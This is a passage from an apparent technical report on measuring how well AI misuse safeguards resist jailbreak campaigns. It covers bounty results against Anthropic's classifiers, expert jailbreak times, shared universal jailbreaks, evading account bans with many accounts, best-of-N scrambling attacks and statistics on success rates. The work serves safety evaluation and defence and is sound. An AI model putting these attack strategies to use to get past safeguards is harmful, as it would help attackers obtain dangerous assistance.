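In the main test, Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer tell red teamers when it would have banned them and add a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and specialists adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a red teamer would have lost six accounts while fulfilling 30 requests, and each replacement takes four days, the developer adds 24 days to E(30), which moves the success curve to the right by the same amount.

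How long a ban delays an attacker depends on how strict the identity check is. If a phone number is enough to open an account, the delay from each ban might fall from four days to ten minutes, and six bans would add an hour. A developer who relies on bans in a safety case therefore has to measure how long it takes to get a replacement account.

The test needs a similar correction for patching. A developer might update its filters every day with the jailbreaks it has caught. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests before the next update, but the specialists judged that a novice would benefit from at most three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every third fulfilled request or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

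### What red teams found, counted by person

Anthropic has run several tests of its constitutional classifiers in which one can count people or hours as well as queries. These classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For the earliest test, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, each sending at least 15 queries and running into the filters at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

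None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When Sharma and colleagues pooled each person's reports and required full detail, the best participant had six answers. If the harm needs all ten, the safeguard failed in none of the 183 campaigns. The true failure rate could be as high as about 1.6%, so the result supports an RRF of roughly 60 or more against people like these, who spent about 26 hours on average.

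The result is much weaker for a harm that needs only one answer. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the detail, compared with four for the hardest. Some people filed several reports, but even if only 15 people filed those 30, the PFD for the easiest question would be 8% and the RRF about 12. Poor grading probably inflates the count, since Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores imply. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which would be unacceptable in a real product, and a deployable version might have stopped fewer attackers.

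One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the filters to the model. Sharma and colleagues set it aside because the filters themselves had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but it would be a failure in a count of successful attackers, since the attacker gets the help either way.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

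Four successes among 339 people give a PFD of 1.2% and an RRF of 85. Counting only the universal jailbreak gives an RRF of 339. However, Anthropic's chart of the results shows all 339 people passing the first question, so the total seems to leave out anyone who tried without passing it, and the true share of successes was probably lower. For a harm that needed only the first answer, the RRF among these 339 people was 1.

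The exercise was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. But the test lasted only a week, while Clymer and colleagues have months in mind. All four successes came at the end, so a longer test would probably have produced more.

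### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four later systems. Its main measure is the high-risk vulnerability, an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column counts only the hours spent by the people who found the vulnerabilities.

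| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Queries per find | Hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 27 on average, for four universal jailbreaks |
| One filter that reads query and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 100, for one universal jailbreak |
| Cheap filter first, costlier one for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 33 on average, for all high-risk finds |
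| Production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 30, for the only find |

The production system did best, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests, and the systems guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that attackers spent a total of 1,736 hours on the production system, and they report no universal jailbreak.

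Only one participant succeeded, so the "30 hours" figure does not mean that an attacker needs about 30 hours to succeed. Across all participants, including those who found nothing, the rate is one find per 1,736 hours. At that rate, someone who searches for 80 hours, or two working weeks, has a 4.5% chance of success. That is an RRF of about 22, compared with 198,000 per query. A single find is very weak evidence for a rate, though, and the data would fit an RRF anywhere from about 4 to more than 800 for the same 80 hours.

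The participants sent about 114 queries an hour. At that rate, two working weeks would allow about 9,000 tries, so a determined person who wants one answer could make the 10,000 tries per request that Hughes and colleagues used.

Bounty participants had not found any universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The PFD from a bounty therefore applies to people like the participants, and a developer should not extend it to a specialist team.

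### How long experts need

AISI's own testers are such a team. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, so with enough time the PFD for an expert campaign is close to 1. The useful measure is then how long the experts needed. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says it rose from minutes to several hours, and AISI's Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, says from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

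The protection does not extend to every subject. Davies also puts the effort at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a figure from the best-defended subject is a poor guide to the rest. Cyber safeguards have improved too, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

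A few hours of expert work is short compared with a two-week attempt. A safety case about novices can still use the AISI figures as a lower bound on the time needed, because novices should take longer. But if the threat model includes a group that can hire experts, seven hours hardly shifts the success curve, and the analyst should give the refusal safeguard almost no credit against that group.

### Guesses about who attacks

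Nobody knows how many people will try to build a weapon with an AI model next year, or how long they will persist. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry describe current approaches to assessing the likelihood of malicious use as fragmented, and say it is often unclear whether concerns about such use misjudge its likelihood. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but warn that overly cautious inputs could lead to false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

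This is a serious problem for an estimate of yearly risk, which is proportional to the number of attempts. It matters less for the RRF. In the invented example of a guarded assistant, the success rates are 8.0 and 3.45, a ratio of 2.3, whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. The mix of attackers does affect the ratio, but how much varies widely. If half of those attackers were willing to invest six months, the RRF would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1. But in the group of 100 attackers who needed ten answers, having two persistent people instead of one would halve the RRF from 185 to about 92. The mix therefore needs to be estimated most carefully where a few attackers account for most of the successes.

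A refusal rate per query also requires these guesses, because an analyst has to combine it with the number of queries each attacker sends.

An attacker's budget can also change in response to the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues fix the willingness-to-pay distribution in advance, but a real attacker may give up earlier than planned after a week of refusals, or stay longer if partial answers suggest that success is near. Ignoring the chance that attackers quit early makes the estimate cautious, while ignoring the chance that they stay longer makes it too optimistic. If a developer counts an attempt only when someone kept trying for two weeks against the guarded model, it leaves out the people whom the safeguard drove away, which makes the safeguard look worse than it is. The analyst should instead count people by what they were prepared to do before they met the safeguard.

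Some of those who leave will switch to another model, and the 40-fold difference AISI found between two models gives them a good reason to. The developer's own risk then falls, but the risk to the public may hardly change. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the baseline p_none should then include the help people can get from other companies' models, which reduces the first developer's uplift without making anyone safer.

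### Automation and extra accounts

A script can send far more tries than a person. An attacker who sends one query a second for two weeks makes about 1.2 million tries. Even a θ of one in 100,000 then gives near-certain success if the tries are independent. Measuring budgets in hours partly accounts for this, because a red teamer who uses the same scripts fulfills more requests per hour, and the evasion curve reflects it. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use other AI models, paid services and anything else a novice could get. They want the developer to keep testing for as long as the model is available, because the curve goes out of date once better tools appear.

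Bans and rate limits probably restrict automated attackers more than patience does. If a developer closes an account after 20 suspicious queries, 1.2 million tries require 60,000 accounts. The number of tries an attacker can make then depends on how many accounts they can buy, and so on the price of each.

Attackers who use multiple accounts also distort estimates made from logs. Suppose one person makes 50 tries from each of 20 accounts, with θ = 0.1%. Each account has a 4.9% chance of success, but the person has a 63% chance. Multiplying the number of attackers by the PFD for an account would therefore understate the risk by a factor of 13. Identity checks bring the number of accounts closer to the number of attackers, so they help with measurement as well as prevention.

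### Shared jailbreaks

The most serious objection to rating a safeguard per attacker is that attackers can use each other's jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, though they recognize that hobbyists who mean no harm may publish jailbreaks that others then use. If the person who found the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public test had posted it, everyone else's chance of success would have risen to nearly 100% until Anthropic changed the filters. Once a jailbreak like that is public, a novice's own skill matters little, and the PFD depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long they keep working.

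Sharing also changes how successes are spread over time. Suppose ten attackers a year each have a 5% chance of success. They can expect 0.5 successes a year between them, whether or not they share. If they work independently, at least one succeeds in 40% of years. If success depends entirely on a published jailbreak, none succeed in 95% of years and all ten succeed in the rest. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold on expected harm, so the two cases count the same, but emergency services and insurers would treat them differently.

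In a simulation of a sudden jailbreak, attempts begin at random times while the safeguards hold, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. From then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace this allows. Risk rises steadily because the harm still takes months of work, and with the example's parameters it passes the threshold about three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer who commits to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month would therefore act before risk passes the threshold.

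The margin depends on those parameters. Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They also assume that news of a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, but a widely reported one might well attract more.

A weaker point is the assumption that novices spread their requests out and gain nothing from asking more in a day. An attacker who expects the developer to fix the problem would collect answers while they are available. Three requests a day for two months is 180 requests, which would take less than two hours at the pace of Anthropic's bounty participants. A repair a week or even a day later would not take those answers back. It would still deny the attacker help with problems that come up later, and Sharma and colleagues expect novices to rely on such follow-up questions. A quick repair therefore gives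 less protection the more questions an attacker can foresee.

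## Testing a safeguard to estimate the failure probability

To estimate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) per campaign, a tester has to simulate a campaign. The tester chooses harmful requests, decides what the attacker may use, makes n tries at each request and grades every answer. The tester then estimates the attacker's success rate from the counts, and usually has to extrapolate it to more tries than the test could include and report it with an interval. Zhao points out that more observations reduce the sampling error but do not correct unrepresentative demands or a biased judge.

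### Choosing the requests

The test should use requests that the attacker in the threat model needs answered, not a public benchmark's mix of harms, because the measured PFD changes with the mix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable or don't measure what they should.

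The wording of each request matters as much as its subject. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark 25 times each, without trying to write a jailbreak, and estimated the chance that small open models would give a harmful answer to every version. Rewording often shifted that chance by several orders of magnitude. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and the most effective rewording raised that to 19%.

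Any attacker might reword a refused question a couple of dozen times. A test that uses only one wording per request can therefore miss failures that an unskilled person would find in an afternoon. A tester can avoid this by drawing a new wording for each try from a pool that resembles what attackers would write.

### Fixing the attacker's resources

Before testing, the tester has to specify which product the attacker uses and how many accounts, what software and how much time they have. For an automated test, the tester also has to specify the attack method, and a method that is weaker on one try can be stronger over many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. One randomly scrambled and capitalized letters, as in the best-of-N experiments of 2024, and the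 other used a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. The scrambling attack had the lower success rate on a single try but overtook the other by the fifteenth. A tester who chose the attack by its single-try success rate would have underestimated an attacker with 15 tries.

The tester should also make all n tries at each request, even after one succeeds, because the number of successes shows how easily the request gets past the safeguard and the extra answers help detect the judge's mistakes.

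### Grading the answers

False successes add up over many tries, so even a judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of answers as harmful limits the risk reduction factor (RRF) a test can demonstrate. If a model never gives a harmful answer, 100 tries at each request will still produce a false success on 9.5% of requests, so the measured RRF cannot be much above 10. Demonstrating an RRF of R against N tries requires a false-flag rate well below 1/(R × N), which is one in 10,000 for an RRF of 100 against 100 tries.

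The choice of judge can change a result substantially. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeatedly sent the same unaltered requests to a model. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as harmful, on 50% when another model graded the answers, and on about 42% in an informal manual review. The corresponding RRFs are 1, 2 and about 2.4.

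Language models can also be poor judges of answers to jailbreaks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers from four open models under five attacks. Four automatic judges then rated a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

That result overstates how often judges are wrong across a whole test, because people labeled only answers that another automatic judge, the one from StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But when one flagged answer is enough to count as a success, the doubtful cases determine the success rate. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterward.

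Angell and colleagues used the same StrongREJECT judge, with a stricter threshold, when they sent each of 313 requests to Phi-4 10,000 times without a jailbreak. For 27% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful, compared with 1% when they took a single answer to each. Many of the extra successes may be real, but over 10,000 tries even a very low false-positive rate could account for a good part of them.

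However, the judge's false positives do not explain the whole effect of repeated tries. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects its success rates for them and still finds sampling much more effective than a single try. Most successful runs contained several answers judged harmful, and the judge is unlikely to have been wrong about all of them.

A tester can correct for answers the judge wrongly flags as harmful by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. If the judge flags an answer to 40% of requests and half of those flags are correct, the corrected rate is 20%. The tester can also collect several flagged answers per request. If the precision is 50% and the judge's errors are independent, at least one of three flagged answers will be harmful 87.5% of the time.

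The third remedy, from *The Great Pretender* (2026), is to show the judge the same answer several times and count a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes errors caused by randomness in the judge but not errors it makes consistently. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem of consistent errors either, since in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. The safest procedure is for people to read the flagged answers to each request until they find one that would help the attacker. They should also check a sample of unflagged answers, because missed successes make a safeguard look better than it is.

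### Extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000

The tester can underestimate the failure probability by estimating each request's θ as its number of successes divided by n, putting that into 1 − (1 − θ)^N and averaging over requests. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets a θ of exactly zero, so it contributes nothing however large N becomes. The forecast therefore can never exceed the share of requests that succeeded at least once in testing. For the invented set of requests whose θ follows a Beta(0.4, 40) distribution, this method would predict 39.5% at 1,000 tries, when the correct figure is 73%.

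Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, instead assumes that θ varies across requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution and estimates α and β. The chance of k successes in n tries at a random request is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n and B is the beta function, a standard function available in statistical software. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The fit finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. A request with no successes counts as evidence that its θ is small, not that it is zero.

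The parameter α describes the hard requests, and the share still unanswered falls roughly as N^(−α) for large N. The tester can therefore start from the measured success rate at n tries and extrapolate with

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored version. It needs only α from the fit, because the measured rate replaces the part of the formula that depends on β.

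In the Beta example, ASR@100 is 39.5% and α is 0.4. The unanswered share at 1,000 tries is 0.605 × 0.1^0.4, or about 0.24, which gives a success rate of 76%, three points above the correct 73%. It overshoots because the formula assumes that n is much larger than β, and here n is 100 and β is 40. The unanswered share actually falls almost exactly as

(N + β + (α − 1)/2)^(−α)

which is (N + 39.7)^(−0.4) in this example. When N grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000, N + 39.7 grows only 7.4-fold, so fewer requests yield than the simple formula predicts. Using N + 39.7 and n + 39.7 in place of N and n gives 73%. Feng and colleagues provide this correction for small N and large β. It matters most for strong safeguards, because a low average θ usually means a large β.

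Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. For each combination they made 10,000 tries per request, then drew 100 of these at random and used them to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method of dividing successes by tries. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve cases. They attribute the three failures to borderline results or to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never worked.

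SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the twelve cases. In the case with the largest error, about six percentage points, SABER predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and have not found the cause. An underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety case, so a developer should add a margin to the prediction.

The success rate at 1,000 tries was above 70% in all of these cases, so the RRF was below 1.4 and an error of two points made no practical difference. If a safeguard's true success rate were 3%, an error of 1.66 points either way would put the RRF anywhere from 21 to 75. Feng and colleagues left out the most strongly protected models because of the cost, so SABER remains untested on the safeguards for which a safety case would need it.

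SABER also assumes that an attacker with enough tries will succeed on every request. If a filter always blocks the same 30% of requests, the success rate levels off at 70%, but SABER's estimate keeps rising towards 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a share of unbreakable requests. Without it, SABER will eventually overstate the risk, though this error is at least a cautious one.

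The fit also affects how a tester should divide a fixed number of tries among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 tries, α = 0.4 and β = 4, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about 10 tries at each of 1,000 requests. On HarmBench, 80 requests with 10 tries each gave a smaller error than 40 with 20 or 159 with 5, but the differences were at most half a point. Testing a strong safeguard probably takes more tries per request, because ten would produce hardly any successes. A threat model may also have only 20 relevant requests, so the tester can only add tries per request.

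### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

SABER extrapolates to more tries by the same attack. A developer may also want to know whether a large number of differently worded queries will include one that gets past the safeguard easily, even if no query in the test did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to a particular query shows the unwanted behaviour, or θ for a single wording. A query that gets a refusal nearly every time can still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, and comparing these small probabilities shows how close the safeguard is to failing.

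The forecast uses only the riskiest queries in the test. Each query gets a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is, under fairly general conditions, approximately a linear function of that score when the score is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Along this line, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

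Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −log p goes from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies the same factor again for each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
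| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

An attacker who found the riskiest of 100,000 queries could resend it and expect a harmful answer after about 50 tries. Jones and colleagues also compute an aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer if each query goes to the model once. When all the queries ask for the same harmful help, this risk is the PFD for a campaign by an attacker who draws that many wordings from the same pool and learns nothing between tries.

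To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples to predict the results for large ones, with older Claude models as targets. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

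A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer that a failure is likely, but it is too imprecise for most safety cases. If the forecast PFD is 1%, the true RRF could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, and some forecasts are off by more than that. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how to improve accuracy by fine-tuning the model itself so that small tests better predict its worst cases.

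Measuring such small probabilities takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from the model's token probabilities. This measure leaves out other wordings that would give the same help. Jones and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 answers per query.

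Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe copy, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the copy. For example, if only one harmful answer were possible, and the copy gave it half the time but the original only once in 10,000, each harmful answer would count as 0.0002 and each harmless one as 0. The average over all samples would then be about 0.0001, the correct probability. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

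The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it but most outside testers can't. Angell and colleagues tested it on small open models without separate filters. They report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some rewordings in the test set and others among the "unseen" queries. Forecasts for entirely new requests would probably be worse.

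### Stating an interval

An estimate from a test needs an interval that accounts for all the important sources of random variation. Feng and colleagues derive their interval from the standard error of α. Suppose the fit in the Beta example gives α = 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% interval for α is then 0.30 to 0.50, and the anchored formula gives a success rate between 70% and 81% at 1,000 tries.

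This interval is too narrow because it treats the measured 39.5% as exact. With 159 requests, that figure has a margin of error of about 7.6 points either way, which adds a margin of about 3 points at 1,000 tries. To include both sources of uncertainty, a tester can draw 159 requests at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, redo the whole calculation, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results is the new interval.

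Many tests of strong safeguards find no successes at all, and the estimated PFD is then zero. The tester can still calculate how high the true rate could be. If an attacker succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attackers all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

A true rate above 3/n would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. To show that the PFD per attacker is below 1%, a developer therefore needs about 300 attackers who all fail. Any success raises the number:

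| PFD to demonstrate | RRF | Attackers needed, no successes | Attackers needed, one success | Attackers needed, two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

If each of the 300 attackers spent two working weeks, the test would take 24,000 hours, several times the total in Anthropic's first red-teaming exercise. A test of this kind could not feasibly demonstrate an RRF of 1,000 per attacker. The attackers also have to work independently, because people who share findings count as fewer observations.

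The same rule applies to tries at a single request. If none of 1,000 tries at one request succeeds, θ could still be as high as 0.3%, and an attacker with 100 tries would then succeed about 26% of the time. That supports an RRF of only about 4. In general, demonstrating an RRF of R against N tries at one request takes about 3 × R × N tries without a success. For an RRF of 100 against 100 tries, that is about 30,000 tries.

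Spreading these 30,000 tries over 100 requests gives less assurance about requests outside the test. If none of the 100 requests gets an answer, up to 3% of similar requests could still get answers easily. To claim an RRF above about 33 for a randomly chosen request of that kind, a developer would have to test more requests, not just make more tries.

Zhao's customer-support example shows how to state such a result. It specifies a version of the service, a group of users and a unit (one conversation about a disputed bill). The version is accepted only if the upper 95% bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. By the 3/n rule, about 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. A misuse claim would also have to state the attacker's resources. Zhao recommends recording the judge's version separately from the model's, because a new judge can change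 the measured PFD even when the safeguard stays the same.

### Testers and real attackers

The 3/n rule assumes that the people in the test are a random sample of future attackers, which they never are. Testers work for pay or prizes, stop when the exercise ends, and face no risk of arrest. They usually get a list of questions instead of having to work out what to ask. Jones and colleagues similarly assume that queries in the test and in deployment come from the same source, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

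These differences bias the PFD in different directions. People who volunteer to break a model probably know more about jailbreaks than most would-be attackers, which makes the measured PFD too high for novices. But a test of a few weeks leaves out people who would persist for a year. It also leaves out anyone whose method the organizers did not think of or would not allow, such as using stolen accounts.

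A small group missing from the test can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose that 300 testers all fail, which bounds the PFD at 1%, but 2% of real attackers are specialists unlike any of the testers, and half of them succeed. The specialists add one percentage point to the PFD, which doubles the bound. Testing another 300 people of the original kind would tighten the interval but would not reveal the risk from specialists.

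A developer can partly deal with this by testing each type of attacker separately and weighting the results by estimated shares. Suppose specialists make up 10% of attackers, and all 30 specialists tested fail. This bounds the PFD against specialists at 10%, so they contribute at most one percentage point to the average. The shares are still guesses, but readers of the safety case can replace them with their own, which they can't do if the developer reports only a single average.

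## Calculating the risk reduction factor

An analyst can calculate a risk reduction factor (RRF) for a campaign from the success rate for each number of tries and an estimate of how many tries attackers make. The following example uses invented numbers to calculate the RRF and then a yearly risk.

### An invented case

Suppose that 200 people a year try to get a model's help with one kind of harmful project, and each needs one answer to one request. The chance that a single try works varies widely between requests, following a Beta(0.4, 40) distribution with a mean of about 1%. Of these people, 70% make 10 tries, 25% make 100 and 5% make 1,000. The tries are independent, and for now nobody shares a jailbreak.

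| Tries | Attackers a year | Chance of an answer | Successful attackers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 8.6% | 12.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 39.5% | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 72.9% | 7.3 |
| All | 200 | 19.5% | 39.1 |

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) per campaign is 39.1/200, or about 0.195, and the risk reduction factor (RRF) is 5.1. Each row works like a separate initiating event with its own frequency and PFD. Chambers describes the same approach for plants, where an analyst can apply layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to each of several initiating events that lead to one hazard.

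Attackers who make 100 tries are a quarter of the total but account for half of the successes. The ten most persistent attackers matter less here than in the earlier example, where the goal took ten answers. If they made 10,000 tries each instead of 1,000, they would add only 1.6 successes a year, and the RRF would fall to 4.9.

Suppose only one in 1,000 attackers who get the answer goes on to cause the accident in the threat model. If the model answered everyone, there would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 accidents a year, or one every five years. With the safeguard, there would be 0.039 a year, or about one every 26 years.

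### Matching the units

When a frequency is multiplied by a probability, both must refer to the same event, as in the earlier example of ten attackers. Here, multiplying the number of attackers by the PFD per query gives 200 × 0.0099, or about 2 successes a year, which is about 20 times too low.

Multiplying queries by the PFD per query correctly gives the number of harmful answers. If the attackers don't stop at their first success, they send 1,400 + 5,000 + 10,000 = 16,400 queries a year and get about 162 harmful answers. These go to the same 39 people, about four each on average, so reporting 162 successful attackers would overstate the number about fourfold.

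Most people would stop once they had their answer. The attackers would then send about 9,100 queries, and the logs would contain 39 harmful answers. That is one failure in 233 queries, compared with one in 101 in the tests. The logged rate is lower because people with easy requests stop early, even though the model has not improved. If the analyst multiplied the 200 attackers by the logged failure rate, the forecast would be less than one success a year.

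Writing the unit next to each number catches these mistakes. Multiplying "attackers per year" by "successes per attacker" gives successes per year, but no units cancel when "attackers per year" is multiplied by "answers per query". Matching units are necessary but don't guarantee a correct result, as with King's impossible accident rate for a valve under frequent demand.

### Adding shared jailbreaks

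So far each attacker has worked alone. Now suppose that twice a year someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, and that the developer takes 14 days to close it. For 28 days in 365, or 7.7% of the year, the safeguard is unavailable in the sense that engineers use for a stuck valve. An attacker who arrives in that time succeeds, and anyone else faces the usual odds:

PFD = u + (1 − u) × PFD without sharing

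where u is the share of the year in which a jailbreak is open. Here it gives 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.195 = 0.257. The RRF falls from 5.1 to 3.9, and about 51 attackers succeed instead of 39.

The formula treats the published jailbreak and the attacker's own search as alternative routes, either of which is enough. It is the same as the "OR gate", 1 − (1 − u)(1 − PFD), that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses for attack steps with more than one solution, and like the gate, it assumes that the routes are independent. It also assumes that every attacker hears of the jailbreak. If only half do, the RRF is 4.4.

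News of a jailbreak could also attract more attackers. If three times as many as usual arrived on the 28 open days, the yearly total would rise to about 231, of whom 82 would succeed, and the RRF would be 2.8. The frequency and the PFD would then rise together, and multiplying separate estimates of the two cannot account for this.

A harder problem is that the share u describes a demand that lasts a moment, such as a pressure surge. The attackers in this case could finish in a day or so, since even 1,000 tries take only about nine hours at the pace of Anthropic's bounty participants. An attacker who works for 60 days meets any jailbreak that is open at some point in those 60 days. It could have appeared up to 14 days before the campaign began or on any day during it, a window of 74 days. If jailbreaks appear at random, twice a year on average, the chance of meeting at least one is

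1 − e^(−2 × 74/365) ≈ 33%

With the same PFD of 0.195 for the attacker's own efforts, the combined PFD is 0.46 and the RRF is 2.2. Closing each jailbreak within a day would shorten the window only to 61 days and raise the RRF to 2.4. For long campaigns, the number of jailbreaks therefore matters more than the speed of repair, provided a jailbreak open for one day gives the attacker enough time to get what they need.

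### Whether budgets or patch time matters more

The Frontier Model Forum suggests sensitivity analysis to find which factors most affect the remaining risk. The analyst changes one input at a time and recalculates. The table shows the results for the invented case, with short campaigns and two jailbreaks a year. The first column gives the number of tries that the three groups of attackers make, and the other columns give the RRF.

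| Tries by the three groups | No shared jailbreaks | Each open 1 day | Each open 14 days | Each open 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 and 100 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 10, 100 and 1,000 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, the RRF is 3.9. Cutting everyone's tries to a tenth raises it to 8.3, while closing jailbreaks in one day instead of 14 raises it only to 5.0. Limiting tries therefore matters more in this case. Neither change alone is enough to reach 10, but together they give an RRF of 18.7.

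The order reverses when budgets are small. In the top row, faster repair more than doubles the RRF because most of the remaining successes come from shared jailbreaks. In the bottom row, repair time hardly matters because half of the attackers succeed on their own.

If better refusals cut the average success probability per try from 1% to 0.1%, and the spread between easy and hard requests stayed the same, the RRF without shared jailbreaks would be 20.9, almost the same as with a tenfold cut in tries.

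Shared jailbreaks also limit the RRF, however well the model refuses at other times. If jailbreaks are open for a share u of the year, the RRF cannot exceed 1/u, so 28 open days a year limit it to 13. An RRF of 10 allows at most 36 open days a year, and an RRF of 100 allows fewer than four. A developer who claims an RRF of 100 per attacker is therefore also claiming that it closes every widely known jailbreak within days, or that almost none exist.

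### Credit for a factor below 10

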